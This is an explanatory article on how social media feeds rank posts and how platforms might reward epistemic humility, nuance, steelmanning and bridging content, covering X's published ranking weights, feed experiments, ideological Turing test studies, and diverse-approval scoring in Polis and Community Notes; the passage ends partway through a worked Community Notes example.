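# Rewarding epistemic humility and bridging content in recommender systems

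## How feeds rank posts and what engagement rewards

A recommender system is software that selects items for a person from a large stock and orders them. On social media, the items are posts and the ordered list is the feed. Early feeds were chronological, with the newest post from the accounts a user followed at the top. The large platforms now mostly use engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by how much engagement each is likely to get from that user. Engagement means what users visibly do with a post: click, watch, like, share or reply. The ranking objective is the formula whose value the recommender is designed to maximize when it orders posts.

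Engagement is a measurable proxy for what a platform really wants, which is something like how much a post is worth to the person reading it. Its main attraction is convenience. "Engagement is easy to measure," the researcher Ziv Epstein told Stanford HAI in *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026).

Researchers have proposed several other objectives. Bridging-based ranking gives more visibility to posts likely to increase understanding and trust between groups that usually disagree. One signal it can use is diverse approval, meaning positive ratings from people who usually disagree with each other. Another approach uses a text classifier, a model that scores the wording of a post, to detect epistemic humility, nuance or a fair statement of the opposing view. Platforms can also rank by signals that arrive later, such as which posts users say on reflection they were glad to see,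 or which authors' claims came true. Platforms would have to add any of these to their current ranking formulas or use them to replace existing terms.

### One request, step by step

X, formerly Twitter, gives outsiders the clearest view of such a formula, because it publishes much of the code behind its default feed, For You. In August 2026 it added the weights for different kinds of engagement. It did not release the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August release, follows one request from start to finish.

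When a user opens the feed, the system first gathers a few thousand candidate posts. A store named Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, and a search model named Phoenix finds posts by other people that suit the user's past behaviour. A second Phoenix model then makes about sixty predictions for each candidate. X (2026) describes this model as a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, adapted from its sister company's language model Grok. Most of the predictions are probabilities that the user will take a particular action, such as liking, replying to or reposting the post, copying its link, or following, muting, blocking or reporting its author. A few are amounts, such as the number of seconds the user will spend looking at the post.

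The system multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For a user *u* and a post *p*, the score is

$$S(u,p)=\sum_{a} w_a \, P(a \mid u,p)$$

where *a* runs over the possible actions, *P* is the predicted probability that this user takes that action on this post, and *w* is the weight X has given the action. (For the few amounts, the predicted amount takes the place of the probability.) In the August code a like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a follow 4, a reply 5 and a copied link 20, as The Space Lab's *X Phoenix Algorithm 2026 Just Revealed What Gets Reach* (2026) lists them. A report had a weight of −234.

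The weights apply to the predicted probabilities that one viewer will like or report a post, not to counts of likes and reports. One report therefore doesn't cancel 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), as some have claimed. Reports are so rare that their predicted probability would barely affect the sum without a very large weight.

The system then adjusts the summed scores. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, so one busy account can't fill the screen. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%. Another step thins out similar posts. The system then takes the top 50, drops any that fail a visibility check, and shows 35.

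Suppose a feed is ranking two posts for one user. In Post A, someone the user follows explains a housing bill and admits its drawbacks. In Post B, a stranger mocks everyone who supports the bill, as the user does. The probabilities below are invented, but the weights are X's from August.

| Action | Weight | A: probability | A: points | B: probability | B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.020 |
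| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 5% | 0.250 |
| Repost | 1 | 2% | 0.020 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Report | −234 | 0% | 0 | 0.02% | −0.047 |
| Total | | | 0.120 | | 0.233 |

The user is more than twice as likely to like A and twice as likely to repost it, but B scores higher entirely because of replies. The discount for strangers cuts B's score to 0.175, which is still higher than A's.

The result is fragile, though, because X also subtracts points for the chance that a user will tap "not interested". The weight on that chance was −43.2 in August, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Peter Mick, a user who reads each release of the code. If the model put the chance of that tap on B at 1 in 590, the two posts would tie. This penalty therefore holds back hostile posts to the extent that annoyed users tap the button instead of arguing.

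Platforms adjust such weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted of the version Twitter published in 2023. By early December 2026, the weight on a like had risen to 0.708 and the one on "not interested" had reached −55.72, according to Mick. In November, X also began labelling posts that fish for replies, and it says predicted replies to a labelled post no longer count. Mick could not confirm from the public code that this exclusion is active. In October, X had introduced models that better predict how long a user will look at a post and which posts people read to the end. These models could help a careful explanation, but they could equally help an outrageous claim or a quarrel, as Tom's Guide pointed out in *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*.

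Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes no comparable table of weights, so its ranking is known in less detail. Its best-known ranking change, a Facebook update called Meaningful Social Interactions, resembled X's emphasis on replies. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) interpret that update as giving active engagement more weight and making each feed more personal. More recently, Meta has been testing controls for users. In October 2025, the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, presented a trial feature that lets users adjust the topics in their feeds, as Vicente (2026) recounts in *Why do our algorithms want to talk to us?* A topic control changes what a feed is about but doesn't determine how posts on the same topic are ranked.

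### An angry reply counts as interest

The reply term in a post's score is the same whether the user would write "thank you" or "you people are a disgrace". If people tend to reply to posts that offend them, a heavy weight on replies will show them more of those posts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, looked for this pattern in the feeds of 715 American X users.

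The researchers recruited the participants in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their For You feed and their Following feed, which holds posts from followed accounts. They also answered a survey based on Schwartz's theory of basic human values, a standard psychological scheme that distinguishes 19 values such as tradition, caring and personal security. A language model that the team had trained on human annotations marked which of these values each post expressed. The researchers then worked out which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the For You feed, and compared that ranking of values with each participant's own. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other and 0 when they are unrelated.

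The accounts people chose to follow matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the posts the algorithm amplified from those accounts did not, with an average correlation of −0.15. The algorithm favoured posts about following rules, tradition and the safety of society, and held back posts about caring for others and being dependable. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and the Republican figure was very slightly positive in a preregistered replication.

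To explain the misfit, Epstein and colleagues examined how participants engaged with posts. Likes and reposts agreed with people's values (0.22 to 0.41, depending on party and action), but replies did not (0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats). Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but in the code Twitter released in 2023, a predicted reply could weigh up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. The proposed mechanism is a loop in which a user argues with a post, the model treats the reply as a sign of interest and shows more posts like it, and the user argues with those too.

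The loop is plausible, but the evidence for it is thinner than the headlines suggested. A correlation of −0.07 is close to zero. The engagement data consist of 961 events from 149 participants, and if 6.8% of those were replies, the reply figures rest on about 65 replies. Stanford HAI summarised the study as showing that users engage more with content they disagree with, but the figures for likes and reposts contradict this. The paper describes its findings as consistent with the loop and leaves a causal test to future work. The partisan gap also has other possible explanations. Epstein told 404 Media, for *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), that X may carry more right-wing content, or that Democrats may be more willing to engage with posts they dislike.

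The best support for the loop came from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. Responding to the study, Bier said that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait (posts written to provoke anger), and that X had known angry replies were the cause. Bier also said that X had since given the predictor a "15x boost" on posts by friends, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but X has published no data to support that reduction. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the code adds 15 to the ordinary reply weight of 5 when two users follow each other, making 20, so the boost is fourfold rather than fifteenfold. In the example above, the boost would raise post A's score to 0.27 if its author and the user followed each other, and A would rank first.

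Besides favouring anger, rewarding active engagement can tilt a ranking toward the tastes of the people who engage most. In a model by D'Ignazi and colleagues, a news item gains one point of popularity when a reader clicks on it and a bonus if that reader also "highlights" it, the equivalent of a like or share. People with extreme views highlight more than moderates do, so their favourites climb. Moderates then click on those items because people click on what is near the top. The team tested this with hundreds of paid participants, comparing a neutral ranking with one that combined a large bonus for highlighting with separate rankings for left, centre and right. The second produced more extreme and more polarized reading. The experiment changed both features together, so only the simulations can separate their effects. It tracked what people clicked on but did not measure what they came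 to believe.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) found that users did not prefer the political tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking selected for them.

### Experiments that turned the ranking off

Several large experiments have removed engagement-based ranking to see whether doing so reduces division, and their results cast doubt on the simple claim that such ranking sets people against each other.

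Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users of X to either the algorithmic For You feed or the chronological feed, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The study ran without X's cooperation, and 4,965 people completed it. About three quarters had previously used the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one, so the study could measure the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

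Switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12. For instance, the share of people with a negative view of Ukraine's president rose from 33% to 41%. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats' views barely moving. Switching the algorithm off changed none of these opinions.

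Switching the algorithmic feed on or off did not change affective polarization, which is warmth towards one's own political side combined with dislike of the other. Researchers usually measure it with feeling thermometers, survey scales from 0 to 100 for how warmly someone feels about a group. On an index combining affective polarization with partisanship, the estimated effects were −0.004 standard deviations for switching the algorithmic feed on and 0.002 for switching it off. The samples were large enough for these estimates to be evidence that any effect is small, even though what people saw differed greatly between the feeds. News organizations supplied 27% of posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the algorithmic one, while political activists supplied 22% and 27%.

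*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists four of the experiments that academics ran with Meta on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. One minimized reshared posts, one moved content from like-minded sources down the feed, one removed political advertising, and one brought back the chronological feed. None had a detectable effect on polarization or other political attitudes, although the chronological feed changed how much political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms.

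Gauthier and colleagues offer a reason why switching the algorithm off might have so little effect. In their study, people newly exposed to the algorithm began to follow conservative activists, and followed accounts stay in the feed after the algorithm is switched off. An experiment that starts with long-time users of an algorithmic feed would miss any effect the algorithm had already had on which accounts they follow. This explanation fits the data, but people who had chosen the chronological feed themselves may also differ from other users in ways the survey did not capture. The explanation also doesn't support the claim about affective polarization, because switching the algorithm on left that unchanged too. Seven weeks may be too short to change such a settled feeling. None of these experiments could detect a change in what people post, because they were still writing for everyone else's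 ranked feeds.

There is strong evidence that engagement-based ranking changes what people see, and one good experiment shows that it can change their opinions. These studies don't support the idea that it makes people dislike their political opponents more. They also don't test feeds that rank for some other quality. A chronological feed replaces the engagement objective with sorting by time, so a null result from switching to one reveals little about those alternatives. Gauthier and colleagues note that affective polarization did change when researchers re-ranked X's feed themselves, moving posts that expressed partisan animosity up or down.

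## What humility, nuance, steelmanning and bridging mean

A platform that wants to rank posts by something other than engagement first has to define what it wants to reward. Humility, nuance, steelmanning and bridging are different kinds of thing, so a post with one of them may lack the others. Humility is a trait of a person, nuance is a property of a text, steelmanning is a relation between a text and the people whose view it states, and bridging is an effect on how groups get along.

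### Humility

Under a widely used definition from the philosophers Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues (2015) in *Intellectual Humility*, a person is intellectually humble if they are properly attentive to their intellectual limitations and own them. These limitations include gaps in knowledge, mistakes, a bad memory, missing skills, and habits such as jumping to conclusions. Owning a limitation involves believing that one has it, admitting it when appropriate, caring about it, and regretting it rather than feeling hostile about it. The attention must be proper because people can attend to their limitations too little, as arrogant people do, or too much, as servile people do.

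Humility is compatible with confidence. Whitcomb and colleagues argue that humble people need not underestimate themselves. Someone can judge their own strengths accurately and still own their limitations, while someone who constantly belittles themselves may not know their real limitations. They also expect humble people to hold each belief about as firmly as the evidence merits, so a flat "yes" can be a humble answer when the evidence is overwhelming.

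Hedging with phrases such as "I might be wrong" or "just my opinion" shows at most that a writer admits their limitations. Whitcomb and colleagues describe a failing student who cheerfully agrees that he can't do mathematics or construct an essay, but doesn't care. He admits his limitations without owning them. Someone who adds "I could be wrong" to every post but never reconsiders one is much like him.

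Humility is also distinct from politeness. In *Limitations-Owning and the Interpersonal Dimensions of Intellectual Humility*, Baehr (2022) argues that some of the respect and generosity people expect from the humble expresses other virtues. D'Alonzo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse*, treat humility as independent of tone. People can own their limitations in a harsh comment or courteously avoid the difficult subject altogether.

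A ranking system can observe only what people do on the platform, which makes humility hard to measure. The psychologist Mark Leary (2018) warns against including behaviour in the definition of humility, because a person would then have to display the behaviour to count as humble, and the measure might pick up something besides the trait. A user who reads a good argument, changes their mind and posts nothing has been humble, but no feed can reward that humility.

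Rewarding humility also raises a question about motive. Whitcomb and colleagues imagine a greedy manager who learns to own his limitations because promotion depends on how humble his employees rate him. They count the manager as humble, but deny that his humility is an intellectual virtue, since he wants money and rank instead of knowledge. A platform could accept writers who became humble for the reward, but it would be worse off with writers who had learned only the phrases.

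### Nuance, steelmanning and bridging

A text is nuanced if it presents several considerations or qualifications that bear on a question. Nuance is the easiest of the four qualities to look for in the text alone, because a reader doesn't need to know what the author thinks or how other people react. The reader does need to know the subject well enough to tell which caveats are relevant, since irrelevant ones don't make a text more nuanced.

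Steelmanning means stating an opposing view in its strongest form, in terms its holders would accept. *The Ideological Turing Test* (Brand, Brady and Stafford, 2025) connects it to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's rule that you should restate your opponents' position so well that they thank you and wish they had put it that way. Checking this requires asking people who hold the view, not just reading the text. The definition's two requirements can also conflict, because the strongest version of a view may not be one its holders accept.

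Bridging increases mutual understanding and trust between opposed groups. The groups may still disagree but argue more productively. Bridging is an effect, so it depends on who sees a post and what they already thought of each other. The same post might bridge groups in one country and not in another. Diverse approval is evidence of bridging, but either can occur without the other. For example, people from both parties may like a video of a dog on a skateboard without thinking any better of each other.

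### One claim in four posts

Suppose people are arguing over whether voters should have to show photo identification. The four posts below are invented.

| Post | Text | Strong on | Weak on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "I've never worked at a polling station, and last month I misread a study on this and had to correct myself. I still think the people behind ID laws want to stop others voting. If I've missed something, tell me and I'll post it here." | Humility | Bridging |
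| B | "ID checks can stop impersonation but not errors in postal votes. They can cost a poor voter a day's pay, though free cards would help. They may make losers readier to accept a result. On balance they're worth it, and anyone who disagrees can't think." | Nuance | Humility |
| C | "I'm against ID laws, but here is the case for them. You show ID to collect a parcel, and a vote matters more than a parcel. The losing side has to trust the count, and one check that applies to everybody helps them do that." | Steelmanning | Nuance |
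| D | "Send every citizen a free ID card. Then ask every voter to show it. Nobody loses a vote and nobody steals one. It's that simple." | Bridging | Humility |

Post A's author admits a gap in knowledge and a past mistake, and invites correction, but also accuses supporters of ID laws of bad faith, so the post will probably divide readers along the usual lines. Post B weighs several considerations, then insults everyone who weighs them differently. Post C makes the supporters' case in words they might use themselves, but presents only that side. Post D is glib and overconfident, and overlooks people who lack documents to prove their citizenship. But it offers each side what it most wants, so both could well approve of it.

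A feed that rewarded humility would put A first, while one that rewarded diverse approval would probably put D first and A near the bottom. Adding the two signals doesn't remove the conflict, because someone still has to choose how much weight each gets. The table's rating of D as strong on bridging is also only a guess about readers. To confirm it, a researcher would have to test whether supporters and opponents trusted each other more after reading D.

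### The ideological Turing test

Steelmanning has the clearest test of the four. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed it in a 2011 blog post, *The Ideological Turing Test*. In Alan Turing's test, a judge talks with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Caplan replaced the machine with a person pretending to hold a political view.

Caplan, a libertarian, was responding to a remark by another economist, Paul Krugman, that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives can't explain what liberals think. He offered to settle the matter with a bet. Caplan would join a chat room with five liberal social scientists, liberal readers would question everyone for an hour, and the readers would then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, with libertarian readers asking the questions and voting.

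Later experiments still used judges who hold the view but mostly dropped the questioning. In 2019 Adam Mastroianni, Jason Dana and Kris Nichols ran a written version with American partisans, later published in Experimental History as *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*. They asked 902 people to write at least 100 words beginning "I'm a Democrat because" or "I'm a Republican because", and assigned the openings at random, so about half the writers were pretending. Another 746 partisans each read 16 of the statements and guessed which were real. Writers earned a bonus for convincing most of their readers, and readers earned one for guessing correctly.

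Readers did no better than chance at telling real statements from pretended ones, even when the statements were presented as coming from their own party. They guessed "real" too often, and their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. Strong partisans were as good at pretending as people with weaker loyalties.

Brand and colleagues used a different measure. They recruited 600 people in Britain, 100 from each side of three disputes: Brexit, Covid-19 vaccines and veganism. Each person gave three reasons for their own position and three imitations, which were reasons someone on the other side might give. A separate group of 1,200 people then rated how far they agreed with each reason, from 1 to 7, without knowing who had written it. An imitation passed if people who held the view rated it at least as high as their average rating for their own side's reasons, rounded to a whole number. By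 this relative standard, about 54% of imitations passed on vaccines, 65% on Brexit and 71% on veganism.

Those figures may look more favorable than they should because the researchers removed sarcasm and insults from the reasons before anyone rated them. For example, one writer had described vaccine refusers as "idiots" who expect to become magnetic, but raters saw only a first-person statement of that belief. A platform would be ranking the original text, including the insult.

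The pass mark also varied between groups. Non-vegans rated their own side's reasons only 4.49 on average, which rounds to 4 ("neither agree nor disagree"), so a vegan's imitation of a non-vegan could pass without non-vegans agreeing with it. When Brand and colleagues required agreement (6 or 7), the pass rate for vegans fell from 71% to 32%, while the rate for non-vegans imitating vegans stayed at 71%. They regard that gap as an artefact, since vegans readily agree with any reason for veganism and non-vegans are lukewarm about reasons on either side.

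A third experiment was less encouraging. In *The straw man effect* (2022), Mike Yeomans paid partisans to describe the most common arguments for and against ObamaCare, the American health care law. The partisans had limited ability to imitate their opponents, and their imitations were generally less extreme than the real arguments. Political knowledge helped people represent their own side but not the other.

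The subject matter may explain some of the disagreement, but the choice of judge probably matters too. Yeomans used language-processing software to compare imitations with genuine arguments, and the human participants in that study also had trouble telling them apart. In the experiment with Democrats and Republicans, a statistical model trained on the statements classified about 70% of them correctly, so the fakes differed from the real statements in ways that human readers missed. Convincing ordinary readers is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than it seems, especially when the text is 100 words long and nobody can ask a follow-up question.

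Stating the other side's view may also change the person who states it. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, had 203 participants argue for their own side or the opposite one, either in writing or in an anonymous text debate. People who wrote for the opposite side felt warmer towards their opponents immediately afterwards, by 0.45 standard deviations, but the effect had disappeared at a follow-up two to six weeks later. People who debated for the opposite side felt warmer by 0.26 standard deviations immediately afterwards and by 0.37 at the follow-up.

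The lasting effect among debaters is encouraging but uncertain. Gamba and colleagues could not detect a difference between debaters who switched sides and those who argued their own, and they ran the debates and the writing sessions as separate studies, without randomly assigning people to one or the other. Participants whom judges found convincing warmed no more than the others, although the estimates were imprecise. If that result holds up, a score for how well someone steelmans would be a poor guide to whether the exercise improved relations, even for the writer. The study didn't measure the effect on people who only read the arguments.

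### A fair imitation may be a weak argument

Passing the test shows that someone can sound like a typical holder of a view, not that they can make the best case for it. A weak argument will pass if most holders like it, and a brilliant one may fail if few of them have heard it. Brand and colleagues deliberately built their experiment this way. They asked writers what reasons a person on the other side "might give", and asked raters whether they agreed with a reason, not whether it was a good one. They think open-mindedness has more to do with knowing the range of reasons people actually have than with constructing a single best one.

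The law professor Ilya Somin, a libertarian, tried to write as a liberal and reported on the blog Volokh Conspiracy that more readers thought the attempt had failed than succeeded. Somin attributed this partly to readers already knowing who the author was, and partly to the imitation containing little of the aggressive rhetoric that liberals direct at libertarians and conservatives. Adding some of that rhetoric would have made the imitation more convincing without improving the argument.

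Gamba and colleagues dealt with this by asking judges both who made the best argument and who was pretending. Participants had to succeed on both questions to win. This test is closer to the full meaning of steelmanning than Caplan's single vote, and it measures the two kinds of success separately.

A restated argument can also be too strong. *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), a conference paper on argumentation, uses "iron man" for the mistake of making an opponent's argument stronger than it deserves. Suppose post C had defended ID laws with an ingenious argument that no supporter had ever made. The argument might help readers judge whether ID laws are a good idea, but it would mislead them about what supporters think. Caplan made the opposite complaint in a later post for Econlib (2015), that people too often assume a view's best defenders are barely better than its ordinary supporters. A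 platform has reason to prefer the typical version of an argument if it is trying to improve understanding between groups, and the strongest version if it is trying to help users test their beliefs.

### Language models as judges and imitators

A platform can't convene a panel of judges for every post, so it might use a language model instead. In May 2024, Mastroianni and colleagues gave ChatGPT 48 of their statements and the same instructions they had given human readers. The humans had labelled too many statements real, and ChatGPT did so even more often. The model was GPT-4, which is long out of date, so the result is a poor guide to what current models can do.

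Anthropic instructed its model Claude to be able to pass the ideological Turing test when a user asks it to set out opposing views, Fortune (2025) reported. The evaluation the company published alongside, in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), gives a model paired requests from opposite political sides and measures whether the two answers are equally deep and engaged, not whether the model can pass that test. According to AI News, the evaluation used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and another copy of Claude graded the answers. Even-handedness scores ranged from 66% for Meta's Llama 4 to 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

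Nobody who held the views graded the answers. Two answers could be equally thorough and still state both positions in terms that the people who hold them would reject. The choice of grader also matters. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* suggests that Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5 weighed parts of the same instructions differently, with Claude giving more weight to whether the two answers matched in substance and presentation.

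A steelman written by a model may also miss people's actual reasons for holding a view. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compares the arguments that people and language models produce on the same questions. People who wanted salt shakers removed from restaurants argued that seasoning is the chef's business, while models argued that removing them would improve public health by cutting sodium. None of the people in the comparison made the health argument. It is respectable, and perhaps better, but readers would not learn from it why actual opponents of salt shakers oppose them.

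### Whose standard, and what to score

Before measuring any of these qualities, a designer must decide whose standard applies. The obvious judges of a steelman are people who hold the view, but they differ among themselves, so the designer must choose between ordinary holders and the best-informed ones. The designer must also choose the pass mark, as the vegans' two pass rates show. For nuance, someone must decide which considerations bear on the question, and for humility, how much confidence the evidence merits. Bridging requires a list of the groups to bridge. A feed that treats Democrats and Republicans as the only relevant groups could miss a post that reconciles landlords and tenants.

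The designer must also decide whether to score a post, a thread or an author. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues, 2026) includes proposals for one-click reactions to mark thoughtful posts, as well as a "discourse score" and badges for people.

Scoring single posts is the simplest option, but a post can mean something different out of context. If C's author had put "I'm against ID laws" in one post and the supporters' case in the next, the second would look like sincere advocacy. A thread might also be nuanced even though every post in it is one-sided, because the replies supply what the first post left out. For this sort of reason, D'Alonzo and colleagues showed their human annotators the original post and two comments, although the annotators had to label only one comment.

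Scoring authors suits humility better, because a trait shows over many occasions, but an average can hide how much a person's posts vary. D'Alonzo and colleagues gave each humble post 1, each neutral post 0 and each arrogant post −1, then averaged the scores for each user. On that scale, someone who writes humble and arrogant posts in equal number gets the same 0 as someone who writes only neutral ones.

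An author who is fair on one topic may not be fair on the next. Brand and colleagues suspect that open-mindedness is more a state that depends on a person's experience of a particular subject than a lifelong trait. If they are right, an author's record on veganism might be a poor reason to promote their posts about Brexit, and a platform that scored authors would need a separate score for each topic.

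## Measuring approval across opposed groups

A platform has to place a post in a feed long before anyone could find out whether it made two groups trust each other more. The platform can measure diverse approval sooner, by checking whether the post's likes or favorable ratings come from people who usually disagree with each other. To turn that into a score, a designer needs a way to tell who usually disagrees and a rule for combining the two sides' opinions. The combining rule is easier to understand if the designer already knows the sides, for example because every user has declared a party.

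### Three rules for two known groups

Suppose left-wing and right-wing readers rate three posts, with the invented results below. A system could score each post by the average of the two groups' approval rates, the lower of the two, or their product.

| Post | Left | Right | Average | Lower | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 55% | 55% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
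| 3 | 90% | 50% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Each rule ranks the posts differently. The average ranks them 3, 1, 2. A point of approval on one side offsets a point lost on the other, so Post 1 beats Post 2 even though seven in ten right-wing readers don't approve of Post 1. The lower rate ranks them 2, 3, 1. It depends only on the less satisfied group, so Post 3 loses to Post 2 over a five-point difference on the right, despite being 35 points ahead on the left.

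Ranking by the product puts the posts in the order 3, 2, 1. Under this rule, extra approval raises a post's score more when it comes from the group that approves of the post less. One more percentage point of approval among right-wing readers would add 0.009 to Post 1's score, compared with 0.003 for the same increase among left-wing readers.

All three rules differ from the plain average over raters, which weights every rater equally. If nine times as many left-wing people as right-wing people rate a post, the plain average mostly measures what left-wing raters think of it.

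*Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) mentions an early project that identified Twitter users who called themselves Democrats or Republicans and built a leaderboard of accounts whose tweets members of both parties liked. But most users don't declare a party, and party may not be the division that matters on a given question, so later systems mostly infer the groups from how people vote on content.

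### Polis and Facebook

Polis is an online tool that governments have used to consult the public on disputed policies. Participants write short comments and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's comments. The software sorts people with similar voting records into two to five groups and then looks for comments that every group tends to support.

The score it uses is a version of the product rule. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* defines it as follows, where *A* is the number of people in group *g* who agreed with comment *c* and *V* is the number in that group who voted on it:

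$$\text{consensus}(c)=\prod_{g}\frac{A_g(c)+1}{V_g(c)+2}$$

The added 1 and 2 keep small samples from producing extreme scores. A group with no votes counts as 50% in favour, and a group whose only vote is "agree" counts as 67% instead of 100%.

Suppose a conversation has two groups of 100 people and one of 10. If everyone in the large groups agrees with a comment and everyone in the small group disagrees, the comment has 95% support overall but scores only 0.08. A comment with 70% support in every group scores 0.32. The Computational Democracy Project intends this result to prevent a "tyranny of the majority" by letting even one small united group keep a comment from scoring well.

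That protection depends on the software identifying the small group as separate. If it merged those ten people into one of the large groups, their opposition would barely affect the score. Dividing a large group in two would make its opinion count twice. A comment with 70% support in every group also scores lower when there are more groups, about 0.49 with two and 0.17 with five, so scores aren't comparable between conversations with different numbers of groups.

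Facebook has also experimented with ranking comments by positive engagement from diverse audiences. It found that comments with such engagement were better than others, and that users were "much less likely" to report them as bullying, hateful or an incitement to violence. Luke Thorburn and Aviv Ovadya, two researchers who advocate bridging, described the test in Nieman Lab's *Social media algorithms can be redesigned to bridge divides* (2023), drawing on internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked in 2021.

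Thorburn and Ovadya give no figures, and the finding concerns which comments the signal selects, not how reading them affects people. It is still useful evidence because Facebook could calculate the signal from reactions it already collected, without a survey. A year earlier, in the Belfer Center's *Bridging-Based Ranking*, Ovadya had proposed more generally that platforms reward content that leads to positive interactions across diverse audiences, even on divisive topics.

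### How Community Notes learns who disagrees

The largest working example of diverse approval is Community Notes, in which users of X write short corrections to posts and other users rate them. X says it shows a note publicly if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful.

Twitter began the system as a pilot called Birdwatch in January 2021. It first used a supermajority rule that required 84% of a note's ratings to be "helpful". One side could meet that threshold alone if enough of its members rated the note, and outside researchers warned that coordinated groups could abuse the rule. Twitter replaced it with the model that Wojcik and colleagues describe.

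The model uses matrix factorisation, a method that explains many ratings by giving each rater and each item a few learned numbers. "Helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The predicted rating of note *n* by user *u* is

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u\cdot f_n$$

The first term, μ, is the same for everyone and captures how readily contributors in general rate notes as helpful. The rater's intercept, *i_u*, captures how lenient that rater is. Someone who rates nearly every note as helpful gets a high *i_u*, so their helpful rating adds little to any particular note's score.

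The two *f* terms are viewpoint factors, which place the rater and the note on a single axis of disagreement. Their product is positive when the rater and note are on the same side of zero and negative when on opposite sides, so it accounts for the favorable ratings people give to notes that suit their views.

The note intercept, *i_n*, captures the helpfulness that the other terms don't explain, and X uses it as the note's score. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) calls the three intercepts "General Mood", "Contributor Friendliness" and "Note Helpfulness".

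The model receives only ratings, with no information about who is left-wing or right-wing, and it places raters who judge the same notes alike close together on the axis. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, cite a comparison across 13 countries in which this axis lined up with independent measures of left and right. They also point out that ordinary recommenders use the same equation for the opposite purpose. A film service looks for a high product of factors to recommend films close to each person's taste, while Community Notes estimates that product to exclude it from a note's score.

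To find the numbers, the system minimises a penalised squared error over all the ratings it has:

$$\sum_{u,n}(r_{un}-\hat r_{un})^2+\lambda_i\Big(\mu^2+\sum_u i_u^2+\sum_n i_n^2\Big)+\lambda_f\Big(\sum_u f_u^2+\sum_n f_n^2\Big)$$

The first sum measures how far the predictions are from the actual ratings. The remaining terms penalise large intercepts and factors, which keeps the model from overfitting to a handful of ratings. The penalty on intercepts (λ_i = 0.15) is five times the penalty on factors (λ_f = 0.03), so the model explains ratings by viewpoint where it can and raises a note's intercept only where viewpoint can't explain them.

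X then applies fixed thresholds. A note with an intercept of at least 0.40 is labeled "helpful" and appears under the post. A note at −0.08 or below is labeled "not helpful", and a note in between is labeled "needs more ratings". *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* still used the same penalties and thresholds in November 2026. The current system also requires the note's viewpoint factor to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, according to Andreou and Sirivianos.

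### Two notes, worked through

Suppose 90 people on the left and 10 on the right rate Note A, and 90% of those on the left and 10% of those on the right find it helpful. Note B gets 50 raters from each side, and 70% on the left and 66% on the right find it helpful. The raw averages are 0.82 for A and 0.68 for B. Under Birdwatch's first rule, A would have reached the required 84% if two more of its 100 raters had found it helpful, and both could have been on the left.

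To see what the model does with these notes, fix every left-wing rater's factor at +1 and every right-wing rater's at −1, assume all raters are equally lenient, and leave out the penalties. The model then predicts μ + *i_n* + *f_n* for raters on the left and μ + *i_n* − *f_n* for raters on the right. The squared error is smallest when each prediction equals that side's actual average. For Note A this means

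$$\mu+i_n+f_n=0.90,\qquad \mu+i_n-f_n=0.10$$

Adding the equations and halving gives μ + *i_n* = 0.50, and subtracting them and halving gives *f_n* = 0.40. The same steps for Note B give 0.68 and 0.02, so B now comes first.

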